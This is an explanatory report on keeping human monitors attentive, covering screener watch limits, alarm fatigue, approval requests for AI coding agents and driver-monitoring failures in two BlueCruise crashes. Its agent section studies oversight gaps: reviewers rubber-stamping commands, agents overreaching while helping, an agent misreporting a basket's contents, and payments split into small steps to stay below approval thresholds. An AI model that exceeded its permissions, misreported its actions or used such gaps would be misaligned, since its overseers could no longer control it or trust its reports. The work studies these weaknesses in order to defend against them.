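Two of these fleets have 50 cars per worker, but cars in the smaller one wait about 20 times as long. A large company can therefore safely have more cars per worker than a small one. The model fails when calls do not arrive independently, for example when a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars need help at once. A company should plan its staffing for such an event, or make sure cars can wait somewhere safe until someone answers.

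A worker who checks video feeds from ten cars in turn, for three seconds each, leaves every car unwatched for 27 seconds at a time. In the 2018 Tempe crash, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. No rota would let one person guard ten cars against that kind of error, so a company that assigns ten cars to each worker must rely on the cars to detect such hazards themselves.

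### Time limits and the 20-minute rule

Limiting how long someone watches is a weaker measure, because it leaves the task unchanged. It is attractive because it needs no new equipment and a supervisor can check compliance with a clock. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport staff who screen X-ray images of cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The limit applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted, so a screener at a quiet checkpoint may stay longer. Similar limits cover hold baggage and cargo. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the rules but kept the 20-minute limit.

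Under this rule, each X-ray machine in constant use needs 1.5 screeners, because each person can review images for only 20 minutes in every 30. With 40 minutes of screening and the same ten-minute gap, it would need 1.25, so ten machines would need 12.5 screeners on average instead of 15. The real saving is smaller because screeners can spend the gap searching bags by hand or directing passengers, which also varies their work. But the rotation makes staffing less flexible, and screeners who work in a room away from the checkpoint lose time walking back and forth.

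The limit's scientific basis is unclear. Citing an airport security expert, Buser (2023) suggests in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that it probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. Baggage screening differs from laboratory tasks like watching a clock hand for a rare jump, because each bag requires a decision and some prohibited items, such as bottles of liquid, turn up often.

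In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had 71 professional screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in simulated cabin baggage for an hour at a time. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Everyone did the test twice, several weeks apart, once with a threat in half the bags and once with a threat in one bag in eight.

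The screeners' performance did not fall over the hour, and breaks made no difference to it. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. But those who worked without breaks reported more distress, which might affect their performance over months of such work.

The result depends partly on how the researchers measured that ability. The usual measure, d′, assumes that the evidence from dangerous bags varies as much as the evidence from harmless ones. By that measure, screeners seemed to become better at the task when threats were rarer, which the researchers considered implausible. They preferred a variant that allows for unequal variation:

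dₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

As before, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from dangerous ones is s, which the researchers estimated at 0.65. If s is 1, the formula gives d′. Suppose a screener catches 90% of threats with 20% false alarms, then becomes less willing to stop bags and catches 78% with 5% false alarms. Their d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.4, even though they now miss 22% of threats instead of 10%. Their dₐ correctly stays at 2.2, because only their willingness to stop bags has changed. That change still matters to an airport, because a missed bomb is equally dangerous whatever the reason.

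The experiment does not show that screeners at a real checkpoint can safely work for an hour. Even its lower threat rate, one in eight bags, is far higher than the rate screeners see at work, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Mistakes in the experiment also put no one in danger.

A later trial at an international airport avoided these two problems. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes in a room near the checkpoint, while 19 others worked for about 20. The trial lasted 18 weeks and covered more than 436,000 images of baggage. The airport measured detection by projecting images of fictional threats onto some of the bags. Screeners detected 85.5% of these in the longer sessions and 85.7% in the shorter ones.

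In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute. They also became faster and sent fewer bags to be searched by hand, which suggests that they were saving effort. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez that found a similar pattern at another airport. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, which more than doubled the share of threats they missed.

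The longer sessions may look safer than they were, because screeners could stop when they felt tired. Sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the results for the full hour come from a minority of sessions. Fifteen of the screeners said, on average, that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32. The researchers suggest that airports could allow 30 to 40 minutes if trials elsewhere, including at busy checkpoints, give similar results.

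This evidence weakens the case for a limit of exactly 20 minutes, but not the case for having a limit. It also suggests that the pace of work matters as much as its length, so an airport could slow the flow of bags or rotate its screeners sooner at busy times. The present rule accounts for pace only crudely, by applying only when images arrive without interruption. Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, pace and the other measured conditions combined, so any single limit will be too long for some screeners and needlessly short for others.

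An employer that has never measured how well its monitoring staff perform has little basis for exceeding a cautious limit on watch length. One that wants longer watches could accept the conditions that national aviation authorities set for the airport trial, which were regular checks on detection and an immediate end to the longer sessions if security was at risk.

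## Alarms and approval requests

People who monitor automated systems sometimes have help finding problems. An alarm shows a control-room operator where to look, and an approval request makes an AI agent wait until its user has decided. Both can work better than having someone watch a quiet screen for hours. But every alarm or request takes some of the monitor's limited time and attention, even if adding it costs the organisation almost nothing.

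### Why false alarms lead people to ignore true ones

An alarm can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automatic check tests a pump once an hour, and that the pump has a fault in one hour out of 1,000. The alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and, by mistake, in 2% of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours, the operator can expect:

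true alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about one alarm in 21 is true, because the hours without a fault vastly outnumber the others. If p is the probability of a fault, and H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, then:

share of alarms that are true = (p × H) ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

The share of alarms that are true would hardly change even if the alarm caught every fault. A more reliable pump would lower that share, and if faults became ten times rarer, only about one alarm in 200 would be true.

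People learn how far they can trust an alarm. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This is understandable but can be disastrous. If only one in 21 of a pump's alarms is true, an operator who answers alarms at that rate, without being able to tell which are true, will miss about 95% of the faults that the alarm detects. If missing a fault is more than 20 times as harmful as a wasted trip to the pump, the operator should answer every alarm.

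An employer can order operators to do that, but the 200 wasted trips will take time from their other work. It can achieve more by changing the alarm. Suppose it installs a second sensor with the same error rates and lets the alarm sound only when both agree. If the sensors err independently, about 71% of alarms will be true, and the pair will miss 2% of faults instead of 1%. Whoever sets up an alarm may be reluctant to accept even this small increase in missed faults, since it is easier to blame them for a fault the alarm missed than for an operator who stopped listening.

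### Alarm standards in the process industry

Refineries and chemical plants have the most developed rules on alarms. Publication 191, a widely used guide now in its fourth edition, comes from EEMUA (2024), an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The American standard is ISA-18.2. The international standard, IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, covers every alarm that reaches operators through the control system.

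All this guidance depends on a narrow definition of an alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), drawing on ISA-18.2 and the EEMUA guide, says that an alarm indicates a problem requiring action from the operator. A message that a pump has started on schedule is therefore not an alarm and shouldn't sound like one. The safety consultancy exida notes that ISA-18.2 requires companies to "rationalise" their alarms. In this process, a team reviews each alarm and records its possible causes, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long they have. If the team can't say what the operator should do, the signal should not be an alarm.

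The guidance also includes limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. An article hosted by the automation company Emerson gives typical figures. Companies copy many of these figures directly from EEMUA.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
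| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

IEC 62682 treats 288 alarms a day as the most an operator can manage and about 144 as very likely to be acceptable, according to Yokogawa's *Implementing Alarm Management per the IEC-62682 Standard*. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* reports that rates of thousands a day are common at plants, and 3,000 a day would mean a new alarm every 29 seconds on average.

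An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. IChemE gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example, and says the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods need their own limit because a daily average can hide them. If a plant's 144 daily alarms all arrive within two hours, its average looks excellent, but the operator faces 12 every ten minutes, probably during the kind of emergency the alarms are meant for. At Three Mile Island, the 100 alarms that distracted the operators came during the accident. Chemical Engineering says an operator might cope with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if they are simple.

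These limits are rules of thumb. An alarm that takes ten minutes to diagnose is more demanding than one that takes ten seconds, and a company could meet any target by deleting useful alarms. Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that good alarms depend on the right choices rather than on a specific number. That is true, but a count is still a useful warning. If operators receive 3,000 alarms a day, the count is enough for the company to know that they are ignoring most of them.

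On 22 January 2018, a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and caught fire, killing five workers. According to exida, the contributing factors cited by the US Chemical Safety Board included a lack of alarm rationalisation and alarms that did not adapt to what the rig was doing, so a reading that was normal for one kind of work could set off an alarm meant for another. The board found that the drillers had switched the alarm system off. This was deliberate but predictable, because the alarms would have sounded repeatedly for no good reason.

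### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff face a similar problem, usually called alarm fatigue. A heart monitor set to sound above 120 beats per minute goes off repeatedly for a patient whose heart rate hovers around that level, and a nurse on a busy ward hears many such monitors at once.

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, warned that between 85% and 99% of alarm signals required no clinical action. Over three and a half years it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of which ended in death. Hospitals mostly report such incidents voluntarily, so there were probably more.

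The Joint Commission responded by requiring hospitals, from 2014, to treat alarm safety as a priority and identify which alarms mattered most. From 2016, hospitals also had to train staff and have policies on how to set alarms, who could change them or switch them off, and who had to respond. The Joint Commission replaced the set of safety goals containing these requirements in January 2026, so the current wording may differ.

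It makes sense to put this duty on the hospital, because it can set the default alarm limits on every monitor in the building and a nurse usually can't. Its records also show which alarms sound hundreds of times a day without anyone needing to act. The manufacturer has some control too, but it doesn't know which patients a ward treats.

### How approval requests work

A coding agent usually works inside a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits what it can change. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox determines where its Codex agent can write files and whether it can reach the internet. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user, for example before acting outside the sandbox. The user can allow the action once or allow that type of action for the rest of the session. Anthropic's Claude Code was originally stricter and by default asked before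 every file change and every command, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes.

Reviewing the finished program can't replace these checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, if an agent uploads a password to a public website while fixing a bug, the fix itself may still look perfect.

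An approval request resembles an alarm, but ignoring the request stops the agent and the user's project, whereas a plant carries on when an operator ignores an alarm. The user can clear the request most quickly by approving it.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval requests, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, also approves about 99%.

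It is more telling that users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of plans, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. But they may do so because they want something different, rather than because the plan is dangerous.

The best evidence is Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check reviewed the same commands and blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. Adding human review to the check would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

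Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers did badly, because they missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and some may not have understood the commands, so a programmer protecting a company's database would probably do better. But if people miss most dangerous commands when they are fresh, sending them fewer requests will not be enough.

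### Why people stop reading

Approval requests often give users too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In 31 of the 290 reports of file problems analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had approved commands whose effects they couldn't see. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. Users have little reason to keep reading requests if they learn nothing from them.

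People who monitor automated systems also have other work to do. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read approval requests carefully, while 13 used the "Always Allow" option just to dismiss them.

Such choices can remove far more oversight than users realise. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, such a rule allows almost anything. Another 5% had explicitly allowed all commands. OpenAI found similar rules among a sizable minority of its own staff, who presumably understand the risks better than most users.

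Experienced Claude Code users may be replacing one kind of supervision with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they let Claude Code approve its own actions more often than other users did, but also interrupted it more often. This could be sensible if they were watching where the task was going instead of reading each command. This approach works less well for an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

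### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. Many found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many mistakes got through.

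*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory study of how well people do when the tests pass but the code is wrong. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a mistake that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it contained a mistake that the tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

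Participants fixed 28 of the 71 undetected mistakes for which there were usable results. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. Those who succeeded spent almost twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. An organisation therefore learns little from asking users whether they are sure, and gains little from choosing reviewers because they use agents every day.

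A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When an undetected mistake came straight after a task with failed tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people, but the pattern fits what people said in earlier interviews for the same study. One had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If the effect is real, a month-old incident will do little to keep reviewers alert.

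### Better information

One remedy is to make the agent's work easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 people, using an agent that searches and carries out tasks on the web.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent using its existing display, which was a long list of steps and screenshots. They and the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes and ten of twelve when comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

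The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list showing whether the agent had met each of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements, with links to the evidence for each, and compared it with the old display. With the new interface, participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, down from 271. Accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. This may be because the interface put a green tick next to any requirement the agent had marked as met, even when the agent was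 wrong. An organisation that measured only speed and user confidence would have missed both the lack of a clear improvement in accuracy and the higher confidence in wrong answers.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains from changing the approval request itself. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some requests were harmful only because of earlier steps. For example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval request.

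| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

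Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around the effect seemed to help further, but this could be due to chance. Half of all requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to look closely than a programmer who may see one dangerous command in a thousand.

People also took twice as long to review the best version of the request. At these speeds, 300 requests would take about 80 minutes with the short description and 165 minutes with the best version, so a company that wants people to read informative requests must send fewer of them.

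### Fewer requests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced approval requests by having a separate AI model review actions first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's system with 10,000 actions by Codex. Codex carries out 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, where it needs no approval. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user, but the automated reviewer now approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four refusals and stops to ask the user about the other three.

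Anthropic's system lets Claude Code read files and edit the user's project without review, since users can usually reverse those edits. An automated check reviews riskier actions, and the system goes back to prompting the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The check is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so users don't need to review those requests. The system should not request approval when the right answer is always yes or always no, which resembles the rule that every alarm must have a defined response.

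Automated reviewers also make mistakes. OpenAI's caught 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help, and the company warns that testers were able to mislead it. An early version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases of such behaviour, usually because it correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Both companies benefit commercially when agents run for longer without stopping. Even so, Anthropic advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable because such changes are rare and a mistake can do serious damage.

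Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how the number of requests could affect safety. The model assumes a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first, then gets worse after a certain number of requests:

share caught = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)]

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is catching 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that an AI model had scored for risk. Of the dangerous actions, 57% went through when the system requested approval for all 125, and 42% when it requested approval for only the riskiest 64%.

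Turan's simulation shows that more approval requests can make a system less safe, but not that this happens in practice, because Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Anthropic's testers performed far worse at the start than Turan's simulated reviewer. Another simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), found that the best policy depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, and that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

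### When asking less is safer

The following example is illustrative. An agent takes 300 actions in an eight-hour day, ten of them harmful. If it asks about all 300, a tired reviewer catches 50% of the harmful ones. Alternatively, an automated check selects 15 actions that include 80% of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 95% of those:

asking about 300: 50% caught

asking about 15: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% caught

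Reducing the number of requests from 300 to 15 in eight hours cuts the expected number of harmful actions that go through from 5 to 2.4. This is unsurprising by the standards for alarms. Three hundred requests is more than 37 an hour, three times the rate that an operator can supposedly manage, whereas 15 is about two an hour. The comparison is rough, since a request may take less time than an alarm.

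Asking less is safer if:

share of harmful actions selected × fresh reviewer's catch rate > tired reviewer's catch rate

With these catch rates, the check must select at least 53% of the harmful actions. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Caught when asking about 300 | Caught when asking about 15 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 76% |
| The check selects only half of the harmful actions | 50% | 48% |
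| The reviewer stays alert and catches 80% of harmful actions among all 300 | 80% | 76% |
| Reviewers do as badly as Anthropic's testers (5% tired, 17% fresh) | 5% | 14% |

In the last row, asking for approval less often nearly triples the share of harmful actions caught, but most still go through. In that case, the company would do better to let the automated check block suspicious actions, or to run the agent where it can't do serious damage.

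The example also assumes that people pay closer attention when they get fewer requests, which may not be true. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, an AI model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that should have been blocked. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so removing harmless requests did not make people noticeably more careful. But sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

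People in a third group wrote their own rules in advance for whether the agent could always do things like spend money, had to ask first, or could never do them. They received 10.9 requests on average, fewer than the people who decided on everything. But they were also less well protected, blocking only about 40% of the seven unrequested actions. They had mostly told the agent to ask, then said yes when it did. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, so the figures are weaker evidence of how people would respond to real danger.

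Counting harmful actions also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose in the original example the check misses two of the ten harmful actions, and each of those two does ten times as much damage as any of the others. Asking about all 300 actions would then prevent 50% of the damage, but asking about 15 would prevent only 27%. An automated check is also likely to miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Approve What, Exactly?* gives the example of a large payment split into small ones, each below the amount that would trigger a request. The system could catch this by keeping a running total, but a reviewer who saw only the selected requests could not catch it.

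Companies can make the remaining requests easier to answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether an action can be undone, which would help them decide where to focus their attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train reviewers to recognise fatigue and rotate them, although a programmer working alone has nobody to hand over to. A company that wants to send fewer requests should also check some of the actions it no longer asks about, because it can't tell from its approval log how many harmful ones the automated check let through.

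## Checking whether operators are paying attention

An approval log shows that a user clicked "allow", and a rota shows that an operator was on shift, but neither shows whether the person was paying attention. To find out, an organisation must check whether the people monitoring a system respond to prompts, where they look, or whether they notice what they are meant to notice. Noticing matters most but is the hardest to measure during real work.

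### Hands, eyes and buttons

Many partly automated cars infer attention from torque, the twisting force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. This is a poor measure because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road with a grip too light to register. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla's automated system was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. The torque data alone don't show where the driver was looking.

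Cameras come closer to measuring attention. In Ford's Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the centre screen, and counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. The gaze estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the windscreen's lower edge, so the software may fail to distinguish the bottom of the windscreen from the top of the dashboard.

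Railways faced the problem long before carmakers did. The oldest device is the dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes if the driver's foot comes off it. It doesn't detect a driver who collapses with his weight still on the pedal. At Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver had a heart attack in 2003 and his train left the track on a curve, killing him and six passengers. The inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down.

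Modern trains add a vigilance device, which Americans call an alerter. It sounds a warning if the driver hasn't touched the controls for a set time, and brakes the train if there is still no response. US rules base the time on the train's speed, give or take ten seconds:

interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The interval between checks is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in either case, so the rule limits how far it can travel before the device tests whether the driver is responsive. A response shows that the driver is awake enough to press a button, but he may have missed the last signal, and pressing the button can become a habit that needs very little thought.

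Supervisors can also review recorded video, which shows things that simple sensors miss, such as a book on the operator's lap. Video can't prevent the lapse it records, but it can reveal a habit. If an operator uses a phone on a proportion q of shifts, the chance that a supervisor finds out by watching n randomly chosen recordings is:

chance of finding out = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an operator is inattentive on one shift in ten, watching the recording of one shift has a 10% chance of catching them. Watching five raises the chance to 41%, and watching 20 raises it to 88%. A modest amount of checking would therefore catch most operators who are regularly inattentive, provided somebody watches the recordings, which Uber rarely did.

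### Looking and noticing

A camera can show that an operator is looking at the right place, but people often fail to notice what they are looking at. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for signs of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were searching for something else, so the experiment doesn't show that they miss most tumours.

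Noticing a hazard may not be enough either. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues on drivers who detect a hazard ahead but expect the automated system to deal with it. A camera would class these drivers as attentive, and in a sense they are, but they haven't understood that they need to act.

Planted test items measure more directly what operators notice. At airports, software projects a picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was a test and removes the picture, and the screener checks the bag again for real threats. If the screener lets the bag through, the software displays a message that they missed the test. It logs both results, and researchers used these logs to measure detection in the airport trial of longer screening sessions.

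An employer needs many tests before it judges an individual operator. Suppose a screener catches 17 of 20 planted threats. Their estimated detection rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 95%. If they catch 170 of 200, the interval narrows to between 79% and 89%. An airport can easily run hundreds of tests per person. A control room that simulates a few faults a year can't, so it should pool the results of all its operators and use them to assess the task instead of the individual.

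Planted items also make threats appear more often, which probably helps screeners catch them. But the tests cover only the threats that somebody thought to plant, so a screener might catch nearly every projected pistol and still miss a bomb of an unfamiliar design. Screeners might also learn to recognise projected images by their slightly artificial look. If almost every threat they see is a test, they may start to treat a real one as a test too, so the employer must insist on the same response to both.

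The method suits some jobs much better than others. Anthropic used it in its test of approval requests, and a company could plant dangerous commands for its own programmers in the same way, as long as those commands can't run. A carmaker can't leave a stationary car on a motorway to see whether its customers brake. It can test drivers in a simulator or on a closed track, but on public roads it has to rely on indirect signs that drivers are noticing hazards, such as where they look.

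### The San Antonio crash

The NTSB investigated two crashes in 2024 that show how such substitutes can fail. Both involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. If the driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds, the car issued a warning. If the driver still didn't look back, the warnings escalated to a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop. However, the timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds.

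On the evening of 24 February 2024, one of these cars was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he alternated between the centre screen and the road, looking at the screen three times for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds and at the road three times for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered.

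The Ford's driver had watched the road for one second out of five, yet the monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the stationary Honda was clearly visible for the last 1,300 feet, which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. At night it takes longer to realise that a car is stationary than to see it, but another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had adequate opportunity to respond.

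At 75 mph, the driver was practically the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and cause needless braking. The car's automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect the current generation of such systems to react in conditions like these. The owner's manual told the driver to keep his eyes on the road but did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

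The Honda's driver also played a part by stopping in the centre lane, possibly because he was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication. The agency listed the Ford driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause, and the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

### Why a timer on single glances fails

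Ford's timer measured only the current glance away from the road, so a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look back for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour without a warning. That driver would see the road for about 2.4 seconds in every minute and, at 75 mph, would travel about 540 feet each time they looked away.

A rule on accumulated glances adds up the time spent looking away over a longer period. Euro NCAP, an organisation that gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, uses both kinds of rule. As the NTSB describes them, a car with a top rating must warn a driver who:

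- looks away for more than 3 seconds at once, or
- looks away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, with the count returning to zero only after a 2-second gaze at the road.

The table applies each set of rules to some invented patterns of glances, repeated until a warning comes.

| Pattern | Share of time watching the road | Ford's timer warns | Euro NCAP's rules warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 seconds away, 0.2 on the road | 4% | Never | After 3 seconds |
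| 1.6 seconds away, 0.4 on the road | 20% | Never | After about 12 seconds |
| 1 second away, 1.9 on the road | 66% | Never | After about 27 seconds |
| 1 second away, 2 on the road | 67% | Never | Never |
| Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere | 100% | Never | Never |

The second pattern resembles the San Antonio driver's last five seconds. The third and fourth are almost identical, but only one triggers a warning, which shows that any such rule has an arbitrary cutoff. A carmaker could make the cutoff less abrupt by letting the count fall gradually while the driver watches the road. No rule based on gaze can address the last pattern.

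It is uncertain whether Euro NCAP's rules would have prevented the crash. The driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly inaccurate, because most of the glance that triggered the first warning must have come before that period, but he clearly spent much of the last half-minute looking elsewhere. If he never watched the road for two full seconds between the warnings, his total time looking away would have reached ten seconds by the second warning, which he received anyway.

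The more important difference comes after the second warning, when the driver went back to looking at the centre screen. His 0.4-second glances at the road were enough to keep restarting Ford's timer, but they would not have satisfied a two-second rule. A car that kept warning him until he met that rule might have made him look up long enough to see the Honda. However, detailed gaze data exist only for the last five seconds, so he may have looked at the road for two seconds just before then.

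### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai behind it to help. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked, and her car hit the Hyundai and killed both men, who were outside their vehicles or getting out.

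The monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash, and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from its camera two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark object with a straight edge at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB suspected it was a phone and tested the system in a stationary car with a driver in the same position. When he looked at a phone held above the wheel, either upright or sideways, the software recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera's view included his eyes but not the phone, which was in almost the same direction as the road.

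The test used one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman. Investigators never obtained the woman's phone, so they describe her use of it as likely. Still, the test shows that someone could read messages in this position for a whole journey without a warning.

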